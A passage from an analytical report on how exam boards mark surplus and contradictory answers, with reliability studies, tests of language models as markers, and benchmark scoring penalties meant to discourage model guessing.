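Under the AQA formula, a candidate who has written "2, 3, 4, 6" can raise the mark from 0 to 1 by adding 5, but would have scored 2 by stopping at "2, 3, 4". A candidate who has written "2, 4, 6" would drop from 1 mark to 0 by adding 3, even though 3 is correct, because the list would then exceed the limit and each wrong answer would cancel a correct one.

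That last result is hard to defend, because a student loses a mark for a true statement if examiners do apply the rule this way to three-answer questions. WJEC's version avoids this. AQA could clarify how its rule applies by adding a three-answer table to its mark schemes.

### First-n rules

Under OCR's *Biology A H020/01 Mark Scheme for June 2022* (2022), examiners read short answers line by line, from left to right, and stop when they have considered the number of answers requested. OCR wants to prevent candidates from "getting undue benefit" by hedging.

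A candidate who hedges on only one line can lose a mark because of the reading order. If the answer space has two numbered lines and the candidate writes "Neptune, Sun" on line 1 and "Mars" on line 2, the examiner considers Neptune and the Sun, then stops. The candidate gets 1 mark even though each line contains a planet. Examiners also have to judge whether a second item on a line develops the first or is a separate answer. "Mars, Phobos" could be a planet and its moon, or two attempts at naming a planet.

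OCR applies the same idea to longer answers. If a question asks for descriptions of three items and the candidate describes four, examiners mark the first three on the page. If a question needs one developed answer and the candidate writes two without crossing out the first, examiners mark only the first. Here too, they have to decide whether the later passage is a new answer or a clumsy continuation.

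Cambridge International and OCR belong to the same department of Cambridge University, but Cambridge International gives its examiners more detailed instructions. Under its *Co-ordinated Sciences 0973/04 Paper 4 Theory (Extended) Mark Scheme* (2022), examiners read the whole response as continuous prose, even if the question provides numbered spaces. A wrong answer earns no marks but still counts towards the n answers the question asks for, while a neutral answer, which examiners ignore, doesn't count.

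Examiners may ignore wrong science after the required number of answers, but only if it doesn't contradict an answer that would otherwise earn credit. A surplus answer can therefore lower the mark but never raise it. If two answers contradict each other, examiners treat them as a single wrong answer.

The Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Canada uses a first-n rule without deductions. Its markers discuss right answers that are missing from the model list. They can also give partial credit for some answers, which makes the order matter in another way. If a question asks for three answers and the candidate puts a half-right one third and a fully right one fourth, the third earns partial credit and the fourth earns nothing. The college advises candidates to be as concise and precise as possible.

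### The same planets under each rule

Here are the marks for "Name two planets" under count-only marking and the two kinds of list rule:

| Response | Count-only | First-n | AQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune, Mars | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Neptune, Mars, Sun | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Sun, Neptune, Mars | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Neptune, Sun, Mars, Moon | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In its science booklet, AQA gives 0 marks for the last response and 1 mark for "Neptune, Mars, Moon", which has the same pattern as the second row. The first-n column also applies to Cambridge International, because calling the Sun a planet doesn't contradict the claim that Neptune is one.

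"Neptune, Mars, Sun" and "Sun, Neptune, Mars" contain the same right and wrong answers, but they get different marks under a first-n rule. Of the six possible orders, the two that put both planets first earn 2 marks and the other four earn 1, so a candidate who writes the three answers in random order averages 1⅓ marks. AQA gives 1 mark for any of the six orders.

For a two-answer question, the rules differ in which two answers they in effect mark. Count-only marking uses the candidate's best two, a first-n rule uses the first two, and AQA's rule uses the worst two. Under AQA's rule, "Neptune, Mars, Sun" would earn 1 mark, because the worst two answers are the Sun and either planet.

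This makes a large difference to the shotgun strategy. Take the earlier candidate who has four answers in mind, each with an independent 40% chance of being right. These are the expected marks out of 2:

| Answers written | Count-only | First-n | AQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.14 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Under AQA's rule, a candidate who writes all four answers gets 2 marks only if every answer is right (2.6% of the time) and 1 mark if exactly three are right (15.4%). That gives an average of 2 × 0.0256 + 0.1536 ≈ 0.20 marks.

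Some candidates plan their answers around count-only marking. In *Marking*, another OpenTuition thread, a student who expected to have spare time in an audit exam asked about giving six tests when the question required four, with the extra two as "backup". The reply was that six answers with two wrong should still get full marks. Under a first-n rule, the same response would earn between 2 and 4 marks, depending on where the two wrong answers appeared in the list. The AQA formula would give 4 − 2 = 2 marks.

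WJEC also uses count-only marking for some written lists. When a question has many possible answers, such as "Give three reasons why…", its examiners credit right answers up to the maximum and deduct nothing for surplus ones. This is surprising, because an open question leaves room for more guesses. WJEC's deduction on other lists stops a candidate from listing every number from 1 to 10 to be sure of including the primes. Nobody can list every possible reason for a historical event, but giving six plausible reasons still has a higher expected score than giving three.

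### What list rules let through

List rules limit how many guesses a candidate can submit, but they don't discourage guessing within that limit. If a question asks for two planets and a candidate knows only Neptune, "Neptune, Sun" earns 1 mark under all these rules, the same as "Neptune" alone. AQA includes this case in its table and explains that there is no penalty because the student has not exceeded the limit. If the second answer has a 10% chance of being right, it adds 0.1 marks on average. The break-even confidence is therefore zero for each of the first n answers, so a candidate should always give all n.

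The advantage of this over negative marking is that a cautious candidate who understands a list rule has no reason to withhold a doubtful second answer, since it can't reduce their mark unless it contradicts the first. But under a list rule, a candidate who knows one planet and guesses another correctly gets the same mark as one who knows two. An examiner can reduce the effect of luck by asking for more answers or choosing a question where guesses are less likely to be right.

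Under the cancelling rule, some errors go unpenalised because the mark can't fall below zero. "Neptune, Mars, Sun, Moon" already scores 0, so adding Sirius and Halley's Comet can't reduce the mark. An examiner therefore can't tell from the mark whether a candidate made two errors or ten. The floor also limits how much a candidate risks. Someone whose first two answers each have a 5% chance of being right expects only 0.1 marks from them, so writing a longer list can lose them at most 0.1 marks on average.

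But the floor doesn't let candidates gain from shotgun answers, since the proof already takes it into account. On a two-answer question, a candidate who has fallen to zero by exceeding the limit can't recover with further answers. On a three-answer question, the AQA formula allows a recovery like the one in "2, 3, 4, 6, 5", and the floor lets a candidate already on zero try further answers without losing anything. Crossing out the surplus would be better, because it could restore the mark for the first three answers.

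Neutral responses are also not penalised. AQA's science booklet includes a one-mark question asking for the pH of an acidic solution. A student who writes "red, 5" gets the mark, but one who writes "green, 5" gets nothing. Universal indicator turns red in a strong acid, so "red" is relevant but isn't a pH, and AQA treats it as neutral. Green indicates a neutral solution, so "green" counts as an error and cancels the mark for 5.

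Each question's mark scheme determines whether a surplus phrase is neutral. In a one-mark question about aluminium, Cambridge International accepts "low density" and ignores "does not rust". A candidate who writes "does not rust, low density" gets the mark, because the ignored phrase doesn't count as the one allowed answer. If the mark scheme had listed "does not rust" as wrong, the same candidate would not have got the mark.

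AQA's chemistry scheme has a similar provision for reagents. If a student writes both KCN and "cyanide ion" when the answer is KCN, examiners usually ignore the ion and give the mark. But AQA warns that the list principle may apply when a student gives both a name and a formula, so a student who adds a formula to be safe could lose the mark if the formula is wrong.

Neutral padding earns no marks, so this exemption doesn't bring back the gain from listing guesses. It protects students who add harmless detail, but it also lets them write at length without losing marks. In its 2017 biology report, AQA complained of very lengthy answers with much material that earned no credit, which lost those students only time.

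A list rule works only if the question states how many answers it wants, because otherwise examiners can't tell which answers are surplus. AQA restricts its rule to questions that require a set number of responses, so the rule doesn't cover a question that asks students to explain a process. For extended answers that examiners mark by overall level, AQA tells them to ignore irrelevant points but withhold full marks if an incorrect statement contradicts a correct one. Students can therefore add many doubtful claims to an explanation without losing marks, provided that none contradicts the claims that earn marks.

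### Is it fair to cancel a right answer?

AQA gives 2 marks to a student who answers "Neptune, Mars" but only 1 to a student who answers "Neptune, Mars, Venus, Moon", though the second student named more planets. The answer "Neptune, Sun" also gets 1 mark. The first student may also believe that the Moon is a planet, but stopped before writing it. Frary noted that misinformed but timid candidates have a similar advantage under negative marking.

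Knowledgeable students lose little from this rule on average. On a two-answer question, a third answer lowers the mark only if it is wrong and at least one of the first two is right. If each answer independently has a 95% chance of being right, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.9975, or about 0.05 marks. If each has a 40% chance, the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.64, or about 0.38 marks. So the rule mostly penalises students who guess. But a knowledgeable student who makes a slip still loses a whole mark, which could decide a grade.

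OCR's assumption that candidates who give surplus answers are hedging is also doubtful in some cases. In a report on a GCSE science exam, AQA (2024) noted that some students ticked more than one box when the question required one, and that many ticked only one when it required two. Ticking too few boxes can't be a shotgun strategy, so some students evidently misread the instructions or ran out of ideas. Misreading could also explain some of the extra ticks. Under a cancelling rule, students who tick an extra box by mistake lose the same marks as those who do it to hedge.

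When a candidate answers too many optional questions, however, OCR examiners mark all of them and keep the best result the instructions allow, on the assumption that the candidate has already lost time by writing the extra answers. That reasoning is weaker for short lists. Writing "Mars" takes a second or two, while answering another full question may take many minutes, so time alone is unlikely to deter a candidate from adding planets.

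AQA's guide to common mistakes gives another reason for cancelling. If a student draws two lines from a box that should have one, the examiner can't know which answer the student wants to count. Students who change their minds can avoid the penalty by crossing out the unwanted answer. WJEC says more generally that its rules are meant to avoid giving candidates an advantage or disadvantage when they don't follow instructions. None of these explanations includes figures on how often surplus answers are hedges.

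Uncertainty about which answer the student meant is a good reason to cancel credit for ticks and connecting lines, because they have no visible order. It is a weaker reason in a written list, where the examiner can take the answers in order.

A better argument for cancelling credit in written lists is that surplus answers can reveal what a student doesn't know. A student who writes "Neptune, Mars, Sun, Moon, Sirius" shows that they can't tell planets from other celestial bodies. A first-n rule ignores the last three answers and gives this student full marks. AQA's rule gives 0, which is arguably more accurate.

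But AQA gets that evidence only from students who exceed the limit. A student who knows the rule and has the same misunderstanding will stop after two answers and may get 2 marks. The mark depends partly on whether students know the rule and notice the number in the question. For written lists, a first-n rule seems the better default, provided that examiners tell candidates to put their best answers first. It removes the gain from surplus answers, and students don't lose a mark for a late slip.

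## How do contradiction rules work, and do markers apply them reliably?

List rules don't cover questions that ask candidates to explain or describe something. A candidate can hedge on these questions by writing a correct statement and its opposite in the same paragraph, so examiners need a contradiction rule to withhold the credit. To apply it, an examiner has to read the whole response and judge whether any of its statements contradict each other, which is harder than counting the answers in a list.

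### Is the extra statement wrong, relevant or contradictory?

One question in Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *Cambridge IGCSE (9–1) Co-ordinated Sciences 0973/04 Paper 4 Theory (Extended) Mark Scheme* (2022) gives a mark for explaining why a reaction is exothermic. A candidate earns it by writing that the reaction transfers thermal energy to the surroundings. If the candidate then adds another statement, the examiner has up to three decisions to make:

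1. Is the extra statement wrong? If the candidate adds that the surroundings get warmer, that is true and the mark stands.
2. Is it relevant to the question? If the candidate adds that copper is a non-metal, that is false but has nothing to do with energy, so the examiner ignores it.
3. Does it conflict with the statement that earned the mark? If the candidate adds that the reaction is endothermic, it does, and the examiner withholds the mark.

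Under a note beside this question, examiners must reject references to endothermic reactions. Under the general rule, they must not choose between contradictory statements in the same part of a question, so it makes no difference which statement came first.

Some errors fall between the second and third decisions. For example, the candidate might have added that every exothermic reaction needs a catalyst, which is false and relevant but doesn't contradict the point about thermal energy. Cambridge's general rule covers only irrelevant errors and contradictions, so examiners have to use their own judgement unless the question has a note about such an error.

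AQA's pH example, which came up under list rules, also includes a student who gets the number wrong:

| Response | What the examiner decides | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| green, 5 | 5 is right, but green conflicts with it | 0 |
| red, 5 | 5 is right, and red is neutral | 1 |
| red, 8 | 8 is alkaline, and red can't earn the mark because it isn't a pH | 0 |

The third student may know that acids turn an indicator red, but a neutral response doesn't earn the mark for a wrong answer, just as it doesn't lose the mark for a right one. In the second student's answer, a strict examiner could have called "red" an error if AQA had not settled the matter in advance. Litmus turns red in any acid, but universal indicator is closer to orange or yellow at pH 5.

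### How mark schemes say which errors cancel

Exam boards settle many such cases with short notes beside the model answer. Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers* uses NOT for a wrong answer that cancels a right one given with it, and IGNORE for a wrong answer that examiners can disregard. AQA uses "do not accept" and "ignore" in the same way. It also uses "ignore" for statements too vague to earn the mark, and a student who then adds the missing detail can still get it.

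The Cambridge science paper uses R for "reject" and I for "ignore". In a question about the weak forces between water molecules, examiners reject any reference to covalent or ionic bonds, which hold atoms together within a substance. A student who mentions them has probably confused two kinds of force. Another question asks for a disadvantage of hydrogen fuel cells in cars. Examiners ignore the answer that hydrogen is explosive, because the alternative fuel is at least as hazardous, so that answer earns no marks but doesn't count against a better one.

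OCR uses similar words with a weaker definition. In its *GCE Biology A H020/01 Mark Scheme for June 2022* (2022), "DO NOT ALLOW" means only that an answer is not worthy of credit. Such an answer also cancels a right one if the two contradict each other, because a separate rule gives contradictory responses no mark, even if one of them is correct. One question is about a modified form of insulin. Candidates can earn a mark for writing that it is harder for enzymes to break down, but not for writing that enzymes can't break it down. If a candidate writes both, the examiner must decide whether the second statement contradicts the first or only exaggerates it.

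The *2003 Biology Intermediate 1 Finalised Marking Instructions* for a Scottish school exam had two columns of unacceptable answers, one for those that negate a right answer and one for those that don't. The general advice said there was "no hard and fast rule" about when a second answer negates the first. It left the decision to professional judgement, but added that a good marking scheme should cover such cases.

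Some of the Scottish notes were stricter than Cambridge's rule. On a question with the answer "to pump blood", any addition about breathing or an unrelated part of the body cancelled the mark, so a student who wrote "to pump blood and help you breathe" would have got nothing. Under the Cambridge rule, an examiner could treat the addition as wrong but irrelevant and give the mark.

### How much does the rule deter hedging?

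The rule's effect on candidates depends on how often examiners enforce it. In the earlier blood-pressure example, a single guess averages half a mark. If the candidate writes both answers and examiners enforce the contradiction rule with probability d, the expected score is 1 − d. Writing both scores higher on average than guessing if examiners enforce the rule less than half of the time.

Hedging is more tempting when there are more possible answers. A single guess among m equally likely answers earns 1/m of the mark on average, so examiners must enforce the rule more than 1 − 1/m of the time to deter candidates from listing them all. That is 67% of the time for three possible answers and 80% for five. A candidate who strongly favours one answer needs less deterring. Someone who is 80% sure of one of two answers would gain by writing both only if examiners caught fewer than 20% of contradictions.

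The rule also affects candidates who aren't hedging. Suppose a candidate has written one correct statement, worth a mark, and is thinking of adding another. The addition has probability q of being right and earning a second mark. If it is wrong, it has probability r of contradicting the first statement and cancelling its mark. The expected change in the score is:

q − (1 − q)r

This is positive when q > r/(1 + r), which is the formula for the break-even confidence under negative marking with r in place of the penalty c. If a wrong addition would certainly conflict, the addition is worth making only when the candidate is more than 50% sure of it. If only a quarter of the possible errors would conflict, the threshold falls to 20%, and if none would, any addition is worth making.

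So a contradiction rule acts like a penalty whose size depends on the question, and candidates have to guess its size. Uneven enforcement weakens the rule further. If half the possible errors would conflict with the first statement, the threshold is 33% when examiners always apply the rule and 20% when they apply it half the time. As under negative marking, cautious candidates could lose marks by leaving out a point that was probably right.

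### How can a candidate withdraw an answer?

Crossing out lets candidates correct an answer without appearing to contradict themselves. If an OCR candidate crosses out a response and writes a clear alternative, examiners mark only the alternative. For example, if a candidate crosses out "raises" and writes "lowers", examiners mark only "lowers".

OCR's examiners may give a candidate the benefit of the doubt and mark a crossed-out response if they can still read it and the candidate wrote nothing in its place. This helps a candidate who panics and deletes something correct, and it doesn't bring back the advantage of hedging, since only one answer can count.

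The Scottish examiners were more generous with whole pieces of work. If a candidate drew one graph in the question paper and another at the end of the booklet, they marked both and gave the higher score. They did the same when a candidate wrote two extended answers to a question that offered a choice. This is count-only marking, although having to write a second long answer may take enough time to discourage hedging.

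### What happens to errors in longer answers?

Examiners often mark extended answers by level instead of counting points. A 6-mark AQA question has three levels of two marks each. The examiner starts at the lowest level, moves up until the description fits the answer as a whole, and chooses one of that level's two marks. AQA tells examiners not to penalise small parts of an answer that are weaker than the rest.

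A contradiction only rules out full marks, so an answer that would have got 6 gets 5 at most, while one that would have got 4 still gets 4, however many contradictions it contains.

Errors can still affect the choice of level. To reach the top level on a question that asks for an explanation, a student has to link relevant points logically into a clear account, and contradictions make an account less clear. But how much a contradiction matters depends on the examiner's overall impression. A student who is unsure of several points has little reason to leave any out, so levels marking probably deters hedging less than a rule that cancels each contradicted point.

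### Is cancelling credit compatible with positive marking?

Many exam boards tell examiners to mark positively, which means crediting what candidates have shown instead of looking for faults. Cambridge University Press & Assessment states that examiners do not deduct marks for errors or omissions, but its science examiners withhold marks for contradicted statements.

The two instructions are compatible if a contradicted statement never earned its mark. Under the same principles, examiners award marks when candidates "clearly demonstrate what they know and can do", and the meaning of an answer should be unambiguous. A candidate who writes that a drug both raises and lowers blood pressure hasn't shown that they know what it does, so the examiner has no mark to deduct.

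This argument doesn't cover every cancelled mark. A student who answers "Neptune, Mars, Moon" hasn't contradicted the claim that Neptune is a planet, but AQA still takes away a mark. An examiner could argue that naming the Moon makes the two correct names weaker evidence of knowledge. The Scottish note on breathing is harder to defend, because a student can know that the heart pumps blood and still be wrong about its role in breathing.

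Some marking instructions simply deduct marks. Cambridge International's glossary includes the abbreviation "e.e.o.o.", which means that a learner loses marks for each error or omission. This conflicts with a promise not to deduct marks for errors or omissions, and appealing to what the learner has demonstrated doesn't resolve the conflict. The two documents may not apply to the same papers, but a teacher who read both could reasonably be confused.

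Another defence of positive marking is that students already lose time by writing wrong material. AQA's *A-level Accounting ACCN2 Financial and Management Accounting Mark scheme* (2015) tells examiners not to deduct marks for irrelevant or incorrect answers, since students "penalise themselves in terms of the time they have spent". This is reasonable for a long digression. On a paper that allows about a minute per mark, a student who spends two minutes on irrelevant material and then runs out of time could lose about two marks. The defence doesn't work for a student who finishes early, or for a surplus answer of one or two words, as in a short list.

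AQA's accounting examiners gave no mark to a student who ticked more than one box, and withheld some marks for calculations that included irrelevant items. One question asked how buying premises would affect a business's profit. The correct answer was a £19,999 reduction: £16,000 in depreciation plus £3,999 in loan interest. Students could earn one mark for each of those two figures, one for recognising a reduction and one for the total.

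A student who used the full loan repayments of £7,200 instead of the interest would still get the interest mark, because the repayments include the interest. But examiners would withhold the mark for the total, leaving the student with 3 out of 4. They normally gave that mark for a correct method, even if an earlier slip had made the total wrong. Adding an item that doesn't belong is a mistake in the method itself, so withholding the mark fits positive marking fairly well.

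Perhaps the fairest test is whether the wrong statement gives the examiner a reason to doubt the particular knowledge the mark rewards. If it does, withholding the mark is part of deciding whether the student earned it. Otherwise, withholding it is a penalty, which may still help deter shotgun answers, but the board should tell candidates about it.

### Do examiners agree on what to ignore?

The most direct evidence comes from *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, which Morin, Black and colleagues conducted for Ofqual. They recruited experienced examiners for three biology papers and four English language papers. For each paper, they used 100 scripts from summer 2016, all from candidates whose schools had asked for a review of the marking. Each examiner marked 50 clean scripts and reviewed the original marks on the other 50. The researchers then chose responses that had received conflicting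 marks and asked the examiners to discuss why the marks differed.

They sorted the causes of disagreement into four types, and a response could have more than one. Of the 64 biology responses discussed:

- 51 involved uncertainty about what the candidate meant.
- 23 involved lapses of attention.
- 21 involved a clear misuse of the mark scheme.
- 15 involved a mark scheme that was too imprecise to settle the question.

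Answers that mixed right and wrong material belonged to the last group. In one, a candidate gave two correct characteristics of fungal cells and two false ones that didn't contradict them. The mark scheme didn't cover this case, and some examiners ignored the false characteristics and gave 2 marks, while others cancelled a mark and gave 1. Morin and colleagues suggest the stricter examiners may have thought the candidate was guessing by listing every cell feature that came to mind, which would make the response a shotgun answer.

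In another response, about the nitrogen cycle, a candidate described a process correctly but later made a statement that cast doubt on whether they understood it. Some examiners gave full marks. In the discussion, one said that ignoring the wrong material might lead to 6 marks, and another said that penalising everything wrong could reduce the mark to about 2. A candidate's result on such a question could therefore depend more on the examiner than on the answer.

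Clearer notes in the mark scheme would help with both of these answers, but not with all the problems the study found. Examiners also have to decide whether an apparent contradiction is a slip of the pen. One candidate, comparing a man with untreated diabetes to a healthy man, wrote that glycogen levels would be a lot lower "for the healthy man". If the candidate had meant to write "than for the healthy man", the meaning would be reversed. Different examiners gave this answer different marks, and every available mark from the lowest to the highest was used.

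Examiners also missed errors by looking for keywords, which accounted for most of the lapses of attention in biology. One candidate wrote that the blood vasoconstricts, when in fact the blood vessels do. An examiner who looked only for the right word would give an unearned mark. Cambridge warns its science examiners not to give marks for keywords that candidates use incorrectly, but a tired examiner may still not read the whole sentence.

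These findings show that examiners sometimes disagree about contradictions, but not how often. The scripts came from candidates whose schools had questioned their marks, and the researchers then selected the most disputed responses. They didn't report how many of the 15 responses affected by imprecise mark schemes mixed right and wrong material. We therefore can't use the study to estimate d, the probability that an examiner enforces the rule.

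### What larger studies of marking can tell us

Marking in general looks more reliable in a much larger dataset. Bramley (2008), in *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement*, analysed 1,012 questions or parts of questions from 38 exam papers. Team leaders had re-marked samples of their examiners' scripts during live marking, and Bramley calculated how often the two marks were identical. For one-mark questions, the two marks matched 99.4% of the time when the mark scheme allowed only one precise answer, and 96.7% when examiners had to find a point that deserved credit in a short written response.

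Bramley also recorded whether the mark scheme for each question listed any wrong answers, with notes such as "do not accept" or "NOT". Such notes could help examiners by settling doubtful cases, or distract them by adding more to remember. Agreement was lower on precise-answer questions with these notes than on those without them. It also looked lower on written-response questions worth 1 or 2 marks that had the notes, but that could have been due to chance.

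The notes may not have caused the disagreement, because examiners may write them for questions that already attract confusing answers. Once Bramley accounted for the number of marks, the type of question and the range of acceptable answers, the notes didn't improve his predictions of agreement. His category also combined notes that cancel credit for a right answer with notes that only deny credit for a wrong one, so his results can't isolate the effect of a contradiction rule.

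High overall agreement doesn't show that examiners handle contradictions consistently either. If 2% of answers contained a contradiction and examiners disagreed on half of those, overall agreement would fall by only 1 percentage point. Examiners could therefore mark contradictory answers almost at random and still agree on more than 96% of one-mark answers.

Other research explains why some questions are harder to mark, though it didn't test these rules. In *Improving the Quality of GCSE Assessment*, Pollitt sorted questions by how tightly they constrain the answer. The hardest to mark were those in the middle, where students have some freedom and write anything from a phrase to several sentences. Unlike multiple-choice questions, these leave room for unexpected combinations of right and wrong statements.

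Ahmed and Pollitt (2011), in *Improving Marking Quality through a Taxonomy of Mark Schemes*, argued that a mark scheme must give more marks to students who are better at the subject, and set out a classification of mark schemes with that aim. This is a good standard for contradiction rules, which should cancel a confused answer but not a sound one that includes a harmless aside. But the classification is a tool for designing mark schemes and doesn't measure whether a contradiction rule ranks students better.

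Ahmed and Pollitt also argued that it is easier to choose the right level for an answer than a mark within it, according to *The usefulness of detailed marks within the levels of levels-based mark schemes*. If so, AQA's contradiction rule for extended answers applies at the harder step, because it separates 6 marks from 5 within the top level.

In *An experimental investigation of the effects of mark scheme features on marking reliability* (Child, Munro and Benton, 2015), seventeen examiners marked the same 150 English language scripts. Eight used the original mark scheme, and nine used a version with the same content but a different layout, with key terms in bold and guidance placed closer to the descriptions of each level.

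The researchers measured reliability as the share of the variation in marks that came from differences between candidates rather than between examiners. With the new layout, it rose from 0.48 to 0.59 on one question and didn't change significantly on the other (0.60 to 0.58). Examiners using the new layout didn't give more similar total marks, and were still almost 4 marks away from the median on average. Reliability improved mostly because they used a wider range of marks, so the same disagreements had less effect on the ranking of candidates.

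Layout can therefore affect reliability, but the experiment didn't vary any rule about surplus or contradictory answers. *Features of a levels-based mark scheme and their effect on marking reliability* (Pinot de Moira, 2013) found that most of the variation in reliability came from peculiarities of individual responses, which suggests that changes to the mark scheme can have only a limited effect.

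None of these studies isolates a list rule or a contradiction rule, or measures whether candidates hedge less when they know that examiners apply one, so the rules' deterrent effect is untested. The arithmetic shows that candidates gain nothing by hedging when a rule is consistently enforced, but they may not know the rule or think about it during an exam. Examiners' reports can't settle whether the rules deter hedging. AQA's complaint about lengthy biology answers in 2017 shows that some students wrote far more than they needed under its rules, but not how many more would have done so without them.

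An exam board could test whether a warning reduces contradictions by clearly telling some candidates, chosen at random, that contradictory answers earn nothing, then counting contradictions in both groups. To measure d, it could insert a contradiction into answers that had already received full marks and send the original and altered versions to different examiners.

### Can automatic markers recognise a contradiction?

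Word spotting is a lapse for a human examiner, but a simple automatic marker may do nothing else. A program that gives a mark whenever it finds "vasoconstrict" would give it to the candidate who wrote that blood vasoconstricts. A program that looks only for "lowers blood pressure" would credit a candidate who wrote that the drug raises and lowers blood pressure. Students who knew this could earn marks by listing technical terms. To enforce a contradiction rule, a program has to work out what the sentences mean and whether they can all be true.

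Language models are better suited to this than a keyword search, but their accuracy as markers depends heavily on the task. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested how closely marks from GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro matched those of human markers, and whether the models ranked the answers in the same order.

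A marker can get the average and spread of marks right but rank the answers wrongly. If five essays deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 marks, a marker who gives those same marks in reverse order ranks the worst essay first. The researchers measured ranking with a correlation that is 1 when two markers put answers in the same order, 0 when their orders are unrelated and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

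| Type of work | Amount | How well the models' ranking matched the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Structured physics questions | 1,922 answers | Correlation above 0.6 |
| Scientific plots made with code | 1,400 plots | Correlation above 0.83 |
| Physics essays | 55 scripts of five essays | Near zero, even with marked examples |

Giving the models marked examples brought the average mark they awarded close to the human average, but it didn't help them tell good essays from bad ones. An exam board that checked only the average would have missed this. The human markers were also imperfect, and Yeadon and colleagues point out that unreliable human marks limit what such a comparison can show.

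On structured questions, the models' marks were closer to the human marks when they had the official solution. The researchers also gave the models false solutions to test whether they would check the physics. The marks became less accurate, which shows that the models relied on the solution they were given, though they still ranked the answers in much the same order. Relying on the solution is useful when the mark scheme is right, but it could be a problem when an answer contains both the expected statement and a contradiction that the scheme doesn't mention. A model that mainly compares the answer with the solution might still give the mark.

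The study doesn't test that possibility. The researchers didn't add contradictions or padding to the answers, and the structured answers came from two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rather than students trying to gain marks. Neither the models nor the human markers had the official marking schemes for the school-exam questions, which include notes on which errors cancel a right answer.

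The human results suggest that those notes and the accompanying training may matter. Three people marked each of 1,151 school-exam and textbook answers, most of them worth 1 or 2 marks. All three gave the same mark on 883 answers, two of the three agreed on 236, and all three differed on 32. The average agreement between pairs of markers was therefore (3 × 883 + 236)/(3 × 1,151), or about 84%. In Bramley's live exams, examiners with full mark schemes agreed with their team leaders on 94% to 97% of written answers worth 1 or 2 marks. The answers and the markers were different, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the mark schemes.

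More detailed instructions might not help a language model as much. Yeadon and colleagues cite a study of a thermodynamics exam taken by 252 students, in which fine-grained rubrics sometimes made a model's marking less accurate. Adding a long list of "do not accept" notes could have the same effect, so an exam board should test such a list before relying on it.

A fair check would take answers that deserve full marks and make three versions of each by adding a harmless true statement, an irrelevant error or a direct contradiction. A model that applies Cambridge's rule correctly should award the mark for the first two and withhold it for the third. Testing only contradictions wouldn't be enough, because a model that withheld the mark for any extra sentence would pass.

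Yeadon and colleagues note that Ofqual does not currently allow exam boards in England to use AI as the only means of awarding marks, and that the European Union's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk.

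## Do penalties for wrong answers stop language models from guessing?

Like number-right exams, the benchmarks that developers use to compare language models usually give no credit for an abstention, such as "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this rewards guessing, as it does in exams, and helps explain why models keep stating plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks checked in the paper graded answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

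The argument also depends on developers caring about these scores, which they use to choose between models and training methods. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets over three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but its accuracy is slightly lower, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would prefer o4-mini.

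Benchmarks contribute to hallucinations, but so does pretraining, in which models learn to predict text. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that pretraining produces errors even if the text contains none. In their simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model is expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Penalizing wrong answers wouldn't teach the model those birthdays, but it could train the model not to guess them.

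### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding an explicit confidence target, t, to each question. They would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" earns 0. This is negative marking with the penalty set so that answering breaks even at confidence t.

| Chance of being right | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
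|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.5 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 paper.)

The size of the penalty can determine which model scores higher. Suppose that on 100 questions, a cautious model gets 60 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 30, while a bold one gets 75 right and 25 wrong. The bold model has higher accuracy, but they tie at 50 points with a penalty of 1, and the cautious model wins by 30 points to 0 with a penalty of 3. If the question doesn't state the penalty, neither model can adjust how often it abstains to match it. If it does, a single model could in principle do well at every target t by answering everything at t = 0 and abstaining more as t rises.

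Kalai and colleagues want to add these targets to established benchmarks, because separate hallucination tests rarely appear on the leaderboards that developers compete on.

### Exam scoring methods on 31 models

*Check The Scoreboard* tested whether scoring methods other than number-right scoring would change which models look best. The researchers gave 31 models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (university subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). They compared number-right scoring with six methods from education and told the models the scoring rules each time.

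Five of the six scoring methods were negative marking, two versions of elimination scoring, confidence-based marking and assigning a probability to each option. In the sixth, answer-until-correct, the model is told when it is wrong and can try again. On a four-option question, the model earns 1 point for a correct answer on the first try, 2/3 on the second, 1/3 on the third and nothing on the fourth.

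The table shows how closely each method's ranking of the models matched the number-right ranking, where 1 means the same order. The ARC figures are as published, and the SuperGPQA figures were calculated for this report from the published ranks. The SuperGPQA figure for answer-until-correct covers only the 28 models that finished.

| Method | ARC | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Number-right with reworded instructions | 0.93 | 0.99 |
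| Negative marking | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Confidence-based marking | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Elimination, no deduction | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Elimination, with deduction | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Probability for each option | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Answer-until-correct | 0.86 | 0.78 |

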